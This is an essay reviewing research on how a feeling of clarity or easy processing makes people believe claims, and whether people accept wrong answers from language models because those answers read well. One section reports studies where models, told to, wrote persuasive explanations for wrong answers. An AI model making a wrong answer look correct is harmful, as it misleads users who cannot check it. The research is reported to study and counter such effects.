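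Nguyen uses "clarity" to mean the feeling that goes with understanding something. Understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject connect, which lets a person explain it, make predictions and classify new cases. Nguyen starts from the fact that nobody has time to investigate every question fully, and proposes that people often stop when a matter seems clear, much as they tend to stop when a first answer feels right. Anyone who can create the feeling without the understanding can therefore get people to stop before they find the flaws.

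To do this, a manipulator would imitate two experiences that come with real understanding. One is the epiphany, when scattered facts suddenly make sense together. The other is what Nguyen calls cognitive facility, the power to explain new things quickly and easily. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy can imitate these more easily, because they can leave out any fact that doesn't fit. Their account only has to look good enough that nobody investigates it thoroughly.

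Nguyen's first example is conspiracy theories. A believer can immediately explain why newspapers, universities and scientists all disagree with the theory by saying they are part of the plot. Criticism then seems to confirm the theory, and the ease of explaining it away makes the theory feel even clearer. Nguyen cites a Flat Earth filmmaker who told CNN that the universe now felt "more manageable".

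The second example involves no deception. Nguyen once worked at a university that required departments to enter students' test scores into a database. The scores counted as evidence that a class taught "Critical Thinking", which counted as evidence for the department, and so on up to the university's "Core Values". Every link was easy to follow and report. The system helped with administration, but staff who found it so clear might never ask whether the scores measured a good education.

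Nguyen thinks people are most vulnerable to a false sense of clarity where mistakes have no obvious consequences. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges find out when the bridges fall. A bad moral or political theory can last much longer, because its followers may never get feedback showing that their sense of clarity was wrong.

The experiments support parts of this argument. An irrelevant insight can make a claim seem truer, and people spend less time rethinking answers that feel right. But Laukkonen and colleagues measured only how true the claims seemed, not whether participants lost interest in looking for evidence, which is the step that matters most to Nguyen. Nguyen also cites research on legible print to show that people accept ideas they can process easily, but the evidence for such effects has since weakened.

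The experiments also used single sentences and lasted minutes, whereas people can hold a conspiracy theory for years. A feeling that fades within ten seconds can't sustain a belief for that long by itself. Nguyen could reply that a conspiracy theory keeps producing the feeling because it quickly explains each new event. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. Social scientists more often explain the appeal of such theories by the comfort or sense of belonging they offer. Those explanations could also be true, and the examples don't show how much clarity adds to that appeal. Nguyen presents the idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work.

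Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, makes the stronger claim that a clear experience can sometimes compel belief. If so, noticing that an idea seems suspiciously clear might not be enough to stop a person from believing it.

Nguyen advises treating too much clarity as a warning. Many people have learned to be wary of snacks that taste too good because they know companies engineer them that way, and Nguyen thinks they could learn to be wary of ideas that explain everything without effort. Good explanations are often clear too, so rejecting clear ideas would mean losing many true ones. Nguyen instead recommends investigating clear ideas further. That is safer, but people rely on clarity because they don't have time to investigate everything.

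## Do knowledge, ability, incentives or warnings protect people?

Nguyen's advice to look harder at suspiciously clear ideas assumes that people can resist a feeling of ease if they try. Psychologists have tested this assumption mostly with repeated statements, checking whether the illusory truth effect shrinks when people know the subject, expect falsehoods, earn money for correct answers or tend to think carefully.

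### Knowledge

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made false claims seem truer even to people who knew better. For example, someone who knows that the cheetah is the fastest land animal may find the claim that it is the leopard more believable after reading it several times. The researchers measured knowledge with norms for how many people know each fact and with a test that participants took after the experiment.

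They concluded that people sometimes rely on ease without consulting what they know. In this fluency-first model, a person may judge a statement "true" at once because it is easy to process, and searches memory only if they don't. In the rival knowledge-first model, a person searches memory first, and relies on ease or guesses only if the search fails.

Let *K* be the chance that a person recalls the relevant knowledge, *F* the chance that they rely on ease, and *G* the chance that they say "true" when guessing. The chance that they call a false statement true is then:

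- Knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]
- Fluency first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

Suppose that *F* is 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones, and that people who are guessing say "true" half the time. The models predict these shares of "true" answers:

| Statement | New, either model | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, nobody knows the answer (*K* = 0) | 50% | 60% | 60% |
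| False, 90% chance of recalling the answer | 5% | 6% | 24% |
| True, 90% chance of recalling the answer | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The models make different predictions only for well-known falsehoods. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Heck and Schmidt, 2024) describes the difference in terms of response bias and discrimination. If knowledge comes first, repetition shifts only response bias, and only where people lack knowledge. If fluency comes first, repetition also makes people worse at telling true from false. In the table, repetition leaves the gap between well-known true and false statements at 90 percentage points in the first case but reduces it to 72 in the second.

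The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 results better. Shechter and Klauer (2025) argue in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* that this comparison was unfair, because it assumed that people recall what they know as easily for false statements as for true ones. To spot the error in "a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine", for example, a reader has to think of gliders and then notice the mismatch. When they reanalysed seven earlier data sets and allowed for this difficulty, the two models did about equally well. They also point out that a false statement could count as "known" in the 2015 norms even if only 60% of people knew the right answer.

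They then ran two experiments with 324 people. In the first, 198 people rated 60 statements for interest and then judged 120 statements as true or false. Repetition had an effect of *d* = 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible false ones and 0.17 on obviously false ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model did not.

In the second experiment, 126 students at Freiburg read either a helpful cue or an irrelevant one before each statement. The helpful cue for the glider statement was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Helpful cues made students much better at telling true from false but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, but the data still departed significantly from it. Both models predicted that repetition would affect false statements more than true ones, but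 it affected true ones more. This experiment therefore supports the knowledge-first model less strongly than the first did.

A floor effect could also explain part of the first experiment's results. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, used a simulation and a preregistered experiment to argue that repetition increases belief in every kind of statement, but that the increase is harder to measure when a statement is obviously true or false. Shechter and Klauer did test a fluency-first model in which repetition made obviously false statements only slightly easier to process, and it still fitted poorly. However, all their models assume that a person either recalls the relevant knowledge or doesn't, so they can't represent a vague suspicion that a claim is wrong.

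The order of the two processes remains unsettled, but knowledge clearly affects how much people believe a statement before it is repeated. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh tested 68 undergraduates with false statements and later checked which facts each student knew. Among students who had first rated the statements for interest, repetition raised the average truth rating of falsehoods they should have recognised from 2.66 to 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 6. For falsehoods about facts they didn't know, it rose from 3.93 to 4.07. These students believed repeated falsehoods they should have recognised much less than new falsehoods about facts they didn't know.

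Some people may also use their knowledge more readily than others. Brashier and colleagues describe an earlier study in which repeating the claim about the leopard did not sway older adults.

### Judging truth at first reading

Brashier and colleagues suspected that young adults have the knowledge but need a reason to use it, so they asked the other students to rate each statement's truth, not its interest, when they first saw it. Repetition then had no significant effect on falsehoods these students should have recognised, whose truth ratings averaged 2.44 when new and 2.32 when repeated. But it still raised ratings of the other falsehoods, from 3.87 to 4.02. In a further experiment, with 89 students and a two-day gap before the final ratings, the benefit of rating truth first again depended on knowledge.

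In the first of the four experiments, students who judged truth spent longer on each statement than those who judged interest (5.6 seconds, compared with 4.1). The extra time alone probably doesn't explain the benefit, because it should have helped with unfamiliar facts too.

Pooled results are more favourable to early truth judgments. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of *g* = 0.10 when people judged truth at first exposure, and the confidence interval included zero (−0.03 to 0.23). The average was 0.42 when people did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they just read or listened. Most experiments use statements that few people know, so this suggests that judging truth early can help even when people lack the relevant knowledge.

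*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. Participants saw statements about products they presumably knew little about. Those who only read the statements later rated them truer than new ones, but those who judged whether the statements were true when they first saw them did not.

One possible reason, raised by Ye and colleagues, is that people remember their first verdict and repeat it. This would keep ratings steady whether or not the verdict was right. If so, early judgment protects people from the effect of repetition but not from their original mistakes. Ye and colleagues also say the benefit seems to disappear after about two days, although Brashier and colleagues still found it at that delay for facts people knew.

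Turning a claim into a question also helps. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, used trivia that few people knew. Some participants read "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia", and others read "Are the largest lithium deposits in the world located in Bolivia?" Repetition had a smaller effect (*d*) for questions than for statements in all three experiments.

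| Experiment | Participants | Statements | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one form | 100 | 0.87 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Each person saw one form | 325 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| Each person saw both forms | 235 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

In the second experiment, some people first read questions and later judged statements. They benefited about as much as people who saw questions throughout, so the first reading seems to matter most. The benefit was much smaller in the third experiment, mainly because repetition had less effect on statements there. People in that experiment also saw each sentence for longer at first, so mixing questions with statements may not be the only reason.

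Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that a question brings other possible answers to mind, such as Australia. They didn't test this directly, but repetition also increased people's certainty less for questions than for statements. This fits the idea that a claim feels more certain when it has no obvious alternative.

### Warnings and signs of falsity

A general warning tells people that some of the statements they see may be false. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition did not differ significantly between experiments with and without one. When the warning came before the first exposure, the average effect was 0.34, compared with 0.44 without a warning. When it came before the final judgments, the average was 0.38, compared with 0.37 without a warning.

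These figures compare different experiments, which also varied in other ways. Jalbert and colleagues compared conditions within their experiments and found that a warning before the first exposure reduced the effect. Brashier and colleagues put that reduction at about half. Ye and colleagues think that warnings may add little when people are already judging truth, which would hide the benefit in a pooled analysis. Warning people about the illusory truth effect itself has had modest results. In experiments that Mattavelli and colleagues describe, such warnings reduced the effect but did not remove it.

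A general warning doesn't tell anyone which statements to doubt. Information that a particular statement is false has a much larger effect. Across 40 effect sizes from experiments that gave such a sign during the first exposure, Ye and colleagues found an average of −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.03), so people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. They also reported separate figures for each type of sign:

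| Sign that a statement is false | Reported *g* | 95% confidence interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction after all the statements | −1.12 | −1.51 to −0.73 | 7 |
| Correction after each statement | −0.91 | −1.44 to −0.39 | 2 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 | 16 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.29 | 7 |
| Label, such as "disputed" | 0.04 | −0.29 to 0.38 | 5 |

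The figures in this table average about −0.7, which is far below the overall effect of −0.18 but close to −0.66, the estimated difference between statements with a sign of falsity and those without. So they look like changes in the effect of repetition rather than the effect that remained. If so, corrections more than cancelled the usual effect, while labels made almost no difference.

The ranking is uncertain because there are so few results for each type. Ye and colleagues also cite research in which a "disputed" label did little but a plain "false" label eliminated the effect. An average across all labels may therefore hide a real difference between them.

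Signs that a claim is false work only while people remember them or can otherwise connect them with the claim. Begg and colleagues' participants apparently failed to do this with an unreliable speaker. Good advice at the moment of judgment doesn't remove the effect of repetition either. Brashier and colleagues cite an experiment in which repetition still increased belief when people had advice from someone the researchers described as 100% accurate.

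Knowing that much of what they read is advertising may not protect people from the effect of repetition. Bell and colleagues labelled most of the product statements as advertising for some participants and as scientific studies for others. Repetition increased belief in both groups, and the amount of advertising did not change the result. Orchinik and colleagues, however, found that repetition had much less effect on people who had seen mostly false headlines. Evidence that claims are false may matter more than a reason to suspect their source, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

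### Incentives

Participants in these experiments usually lose nothing by being wrong, so they may not try very hard. *Illusory Truth Occurs Even with Incentives for Accuracy* (Brashier and Rand, 2021) tested whether money would help, in two experiments with 1,188 people in total. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes the procedure. Participants rated 16 statements for interest, then judged those and 16 new ones as true or false. Half the participants knew that the researchers would pick one answer at random and pay $1 if it was correct.

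Repetition misled people whether or not they could earn a bonus for correct answers. In the second experiment, reminding people of the bonus with every statement made no difference. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection did not respond better to the bonus either. But the incentive was small, since with 32 statements and one payment, a correct answer was worth only about three cents on average.

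In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) asked 321 people recruited on a university campus to judge whether 120 statements were true. Half of the statements were repeated. One group gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, up to a maximum of €12. A second group gained or lost half as much per answer, and a third received no bonus.

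The money made people slower, at about 4.2 seconds per answer in the €12 group and 4.3 in the €6 group, compared with 3.8 without a bonus. But it didn't make them more accurate. The groups answered 52.1%, 51.3% and 52.5% of the statements correctly, respectively, barely better than guessing. Across all groups, people called 63% of repeated statements true and 51% of new ones. One unplanned comparison suggested a slightly smaller effect of repetition among people who could earn money, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out two participants who had answered "false" to everything.

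The results show that extra effort is of little use when people have almost no relevant knowledge, but not that people would keep trusting ease if it cost them money. Half of the repeated statements were false, so someone who knew none of the answers would earn the same on average whether they called the familiar ones true or false. A stronger test would pay people to judge statements they know something about and make most of the repeated ones false, so that participants would lose money by following the feeling of familiarity.

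### Ability and thinking style

Intelligence could weaken or strengthen the illusory truth effect. Intelligent people may be better at recalling facts that contradict a claim, but they may also take in more of the claim when they first read it, which would make it easier to process the next time. People who like to analyse problems might question a feeling of ease, while people who dislike uncertainty might welcome it as a quick way to reach an answer.

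In *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*, De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues reported seven studies with 2,196 people, six using trivia and one using political headlines. Repeating a claim increased belief in it in every study, but the size of the increase was not consistently related to people's cognitive ability, need for quick answers, or preference for intuitive or analytic thinking.

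This evidence would be stronger if researchers could measure each person's susceptibility well. In *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed many published data sets and found that individual scores typically have low reliability, meaning that a person who took the test again might score quite differently.

Chance is part of the reason. Suppose a person tends to call 50% of new statements and 63% of repeated ones true, and judges ten of each. The expected difference is 13 percentage points, but chance alone gives the measured difference a standard deviation of about 22 points. Many such people would appear unaffected by repetition, and others would appear extremely gullible.

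Such noise weakens any correlation with another trait:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between analytic thinking and susceptibility were −0.30, and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the observed correlation would be only −0.12. A study of 200 people would detect a correlation that small about 40% of the time. De keersmaecker and colleagues combined several studies and measured thinking style in nearly 2,000 people, enough to detect it almost every time. But they measured ability in only about 600 people and the need for quick answers in about 200. Their results are therefore evidence against a strong protective effect of analytic thinking, but are much less informative about the other traits.

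People seem to differ in how much repetition affects their beliefs. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* reports two experiments in which 113 and 430 people made a total of 108,600 judgments, in five sessions over 33 days. The effect ranged from practically absent to large, and these differences between people were stable. Nobody consistently believed repeated claims less than new ones, which supports the suspicion that many of the reversals in shorter experiments are due to chance.

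Why some people are resistant is much less clear. In those experiments, a trait called "preference for fluency" predicted susceptibility only modestly. Zajdler and Schnuerch think better-designed experiments could find other correlations without an impractical number of statements.

### Harder-to-read print

If ease makes people careless, harder print might make them more careful. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that it improved reasoning, but Thompson and colleagues could only partly reproduce the result. In *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015), Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the original experiment on Frederick's test with 16 attempts to repeat it. Overall, hard-to-read print slowed people down a little, much as money did in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiment, but they solved no more problems. The pooled data also didn't support the suggestion that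 it helps people of high ability.

### Professionals in their own field

Few studies have directly tested whether professionals resist the effects of repetition or easy processing when they judge claims in their own field. Research on knowledge and incentives has mainly tested students and online workers on trivia. A student who knows that the cheetah is the fastest land animal has one relevant fact, whereas a doctor assessing a claim about a drug can draw on years of training and many related facts.

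The experiments suggest that such training should help doctors most with claims that clearly contradict what they know. It may help less with a plausible claim about a new drug, because a doctor who doesn't know the answer could rely on how familiar the claim feels. But the doctor might remember enough about similar drugs to be suspicious, while a student judging an isolated piece of trivia usually has no related knowledge to use. Researchers could test this by having doctors judge repeated and new claims about both established and recent treatments.

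## Do people accept AI answers because they read well?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give wrong answers that read as well as their right ones. If people mistake ease of reading for truth, those who can't check the answers should accept too many wrong ones. In experiments they do accept many wrong answers, but it is much less clear that they do so because the answers are easy to read.

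### How well people judge a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers and, in most cases, its explanations. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. The researchers chose many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

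The researchers could tell when a model was unsure from the probability it assigned to its answer. Users don't normally see this probability.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy and had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this second ability as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 59% or 60%, while the models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal spread, these scores correspond to a *d*′ of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and about 1 for the models. The models' probabilities thus contained considerable information about errors that readers could not get from the explanations.

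In the second experiment, 179 people read answers that began by saying the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some answers then gave a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), some a short one (24 to 34 words), and some none. People were much more confident in answers that sounded sure. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no real difference by about four to one.

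Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its own confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers where the two already matched, such as an "I am not sure" answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. Because this was a simulation from existing data, it does not establish that people would do as well with a model that always matched its wording to its confidence.

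The matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that the model's answer was doubtful was of limited use because people often had no better one.

Other studies find that people trust a confident tone and struggle to spot errors. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual participants relied on a model's confidently worded answers to very hard geography questions between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested ways of marking the reliability of a chatbot's answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine. Before learning which answers were correct, participants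 rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63, a very small difference (*d* = 0.16).

### Explanations for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on high-school graduates. Each participant saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They could follow the subject but probably couldn't solve the problems. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

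There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth saw an explanation of why the answer was correct, which another model wrote afterwards. The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues report each group's overall accuracy and the share of correct answers it accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures determine the false acceptance rate:

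false acceptance rate = 1 + share of correct answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For people who saw only the answer, this is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%. The table gives the rate for every group, and *d*′ calculated from the same figures.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |
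| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.3 |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

The paper also lists false acceptance rates directly. These are slightly different, at 54% both for the answer alone and for the answer with a trace.

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People did accept more answers overall when they saw a trace or a one-sided explanation. But the trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by at most two, so it did help people tell them apart. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of correct answers about three times as much as acceptance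 of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", was highest among people who saw no explanation (47%, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups).

Two-sided explanations produced the lowest false acceptance rate, a promising but uncertain result because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. With samples that small, two groups would need to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the drop here was about seven. The required difference should be even larger because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. The paper's results include no significance tests. By the same rough standard, the 14- and 15-point rises in acceptance of correct answers only just stand out from chance.

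After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them see how the model reached it. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the explanation helpful, compared with 36% when they didn't. However, their judgments were correct only 56% of the time when they found it helpful, compared with 67% when they didn't. The reported figures imply that they accepted roughly 84% of wrong answers when the explanation seemed helpful and 22% when it didn't.

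This fits Nguyen's argument about clarity, since people who felt they understood also stopped doubting. However, people were asked about helpfulness last, so those who had already accepted an answer may have been more willing to say the trace had helped. Confusion was also a useful warning, because more than half of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong.

### Making wrong answers look right

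*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look correct. A user may ask a model to explain an answer without knowing that the answer is wrong. The model then does as asked and makes a good case for it.

Ajwani and colleagues took 500 commonsense questions and told three models to convince readers that a particular wrong answer to each was definitely correct. They picked wrong answers that were only slightly worse than the right ones. For a question about what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an argument for "trouble", although the options included "control". Paid raters scored how convincing each answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the model's explanation.

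The average score for GPT-4's answers rose from 2.96 to 3.53. The other two models' scores rose less, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although all three increases were statistically significant. GPT-4's larger increase may partly reflect its lower starting score. The models were also told to persuade, so the experiment shows what they can do when asked for a one-sided case, but not how convincing their ordinary mistakes are.

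Ajwani and colleagues also used a model to identify the methods of persuasion in these explanations. In one set of problems, readers had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. More than 90% of the explanations for these problems reframed the question, for instance by treating "neutral" as if it meant "accurate but incomplete". On the commonsense questions, most explanations selected facts that suited the answer. These methods affect which reasons a reader sees, and would work in clumsy as well as polished prose.

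Language models can sway people even on questions people could answer for themselves. For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 commonsense questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write arguments for and against every answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's argument for a bedroom was that it is quiet and private, and its argument against was that people often share bedrooms. Participants rated how plausible each answer was from 1 to 5.

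| Type of question | Arguments shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| | For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| | For and against | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |
| General common sense | None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| | For | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| | For and against | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

As expected, arguments for wrong answers made them seem more plausible, but arguments for correct answers made them seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can make people wonder whether it is obvious. The gap in ratings between correct and wrong answers may have narrowed partly for other reasons, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

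Two-sided arguments also narrowed the gap between correct and wrong answers, whereas they seemed to help in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. One plausible reason is that the participants differed in what they already knew. People who already know that a bedroom is private gain nothing from far-fetched objections. People facing an integral they can't solve have no view of their own, and an objection may show them where the reasoning could fail. The small study by Palod and colleagues provides tentative support for this explanation. On problems that participants said they could solve at once, those who saw arguments on both sides judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 80% of those who saw the answer alone. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, the figures were 64% with both sides and 47% with the answer alone.

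Expertise may also matter. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that an explanation full of medical terms may convince a layperson when a doctor would see that the reasoning is flawed.

### When explanations help

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes some studies in which explanations helped people use AI advice more efficiently and others in which explanations led people to follow bad advice. Explanations with links to evidence can reduce this overreliance, although few people open the links.

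*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports one of the clearest benefits of AI explanations, using questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. People who saw only a model's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. With the explanation, people agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers, up from 62.5%, and recovered from 47.5% of its errors, up from 27.5%. Explanations by experts helped less than the model's, with people getting 55.5% of the questions right.

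*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit in a preregistered experiment with 320 people. Participants read a few facts about a student or an adult and predicted either whether the student would pass a course or whether the adult earned more than a certain income. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

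The model's explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that this increase was at least as large when the model was wrong. More persuasive language did not make people follow the model even more often. They seemed to resist the most extreme language, and took longer to decide when they read it.

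These results make sense if explanations help mainly when readers can check them. An LSAT logic question contains what readers need to test an argument, so they can spot the mistake in a bad explanation. But nobody can be certain whether a student passed from their study time and absences, so an explanation can only make the prediction sound more reasonable. This is a hypothesis, because no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of task directly.

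Explanations can also contain real information about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers improved predictions of how they would answer similar questions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But other models made those predictions, so people might not benefit as much.

### Is ease of reading the cause?

Most of these experiments changed something that could influence belief without making an answer easier to process. Steyvers and colleagues varied length and tone, Palod and colleagues varied the kind of explanation, and Palta and colleagues varied which arguments people saw. Longer explanations usually take more effort to read, so if only ease mattered, they should have reduced confidence. People may instead take length as a sign of knowledge or care, or find more reasons in a longer text.

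In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) blame processing fluency for what they call the "Fluency Trap". When their 81 participants had no sign of which texts were accurate, they gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and true texts 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = .43). This shows that people can fail to tell true text from false when both read well. To show that fluency caused this, the researchers would also have needed to test harder-to-read versions of the same texts.

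A few studies measured ease or something close to it:

- **Ratings of coherence.** The raters in the study by Ajwani and colleagues also scored each explanation for "fluency", meaning how well its sentences hung together. GPT-4's explanations scored highest (4.85 out of 5) and persuaded most, but the other models scored almost as high (4.55 and 4.46) and persuaded very little.
- **A readability formula.** In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), researchers calculated how long and how readable a chatbot's answers were, and neither predicted how far it persuaded people. The answers varied less in length than those in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with one version only 21 words longer than the other. A formula based on features such as sentence length also can't tell how easy a particular reader finds a text.
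- **Readers' own judgments.** In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts and found the human one easier to read only about 30% of the time. People therefore do seem to find AI prose easy, but the study asked them who had written the texts, not whether the texts were true. They tended to assume that the easier text was by a human.
- **The way text appears on screen.** In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people trusted an AI writing tool more when its words appeared in their normal order than when they appeared backwards or at random. That must affect how easy the text is to read, but a tool that writes backwards also looks broken.

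The closest thing to a direct test used video. In the first study of *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), people found a video with reduced visual clarity harder to process than the original (57 compared with 87 on the researchers' fluency scale) and its message less credible (5.8 compared with 6.2 out of 7), as the fluency account predicts. But viewers of the unclear version may have doubted the message because they suspected a fake. Of these viewers, 74% thought someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% of those who saw the original.

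None of these studies kept the content of AI answers the same, varied only how easy they were to read, and then counted how many right and wrong answers people accepted. The idea that people accept AI answers because they read well therefore rests mainly on older research with short statements, in which repetition had a reliable effect but colour contrast and foreign accents did not. There is better evidence that confident wording, length and the mere presence of reasons lead people to accept AI answers.

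The models in most of these experiments are also several generations old. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and found the text similar enough that they don't expect different results, but they didn't test the new explanations on people.

### Polished prose as a lost signal

Readers once had a good reason to trust well-written text. Writing well takes time and skill, and people who took care over their prose had often taken care over the substance too. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because it is hard to fake. Language models can produce polished prose with little effort, which could leave readers relying on a cue that is no longer informative.

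Job applications provide some of the best evidence that this has happened. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job. Before such models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on a site where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals also predicted who would complete the job successfully, so employers had reason to value them.

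After language models spread, how well a proposal was tailored no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job, and employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take workers less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then used an economic model to simulate hiring if written proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it introduced its AI tool in April 2023. They found no evidence that overall hiring, wages or job completion changed, but they followed the site for only about five months.

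Cui and colleagues found that employers adapted quickly. Employers could not see who had used the tool, but the correlation between a well-tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, starting in the first month. It fell further among employers who had recently hired on the site. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score rose by 22%. Employers relied less on a cue that had lost its value, much as Unkelbach's participants learned to distrust easy-to-read statements. Reputation scores are harder to fake, but relying on them may make it harder for newcomers to find work.

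Complex scientific prose is usually harder to read, but it was a sign of quality until AI began helping to write papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them, and scored the complexity of their writing by the length of sentences and words. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

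This study shows that a quality of writing can stop being a sign of good research and even become a sign of weak research. It doesn't show that AI made the research worse, because authors who use AI may differ from those who don't, and detecting AI use statistically from abstracts misses authors who edited the text heavily. It also doesn't show that easy prose fooled anyone. Reviewers gave the complex AI-assisted papers lower marks, so they evidently weren't misled by all of the polish.

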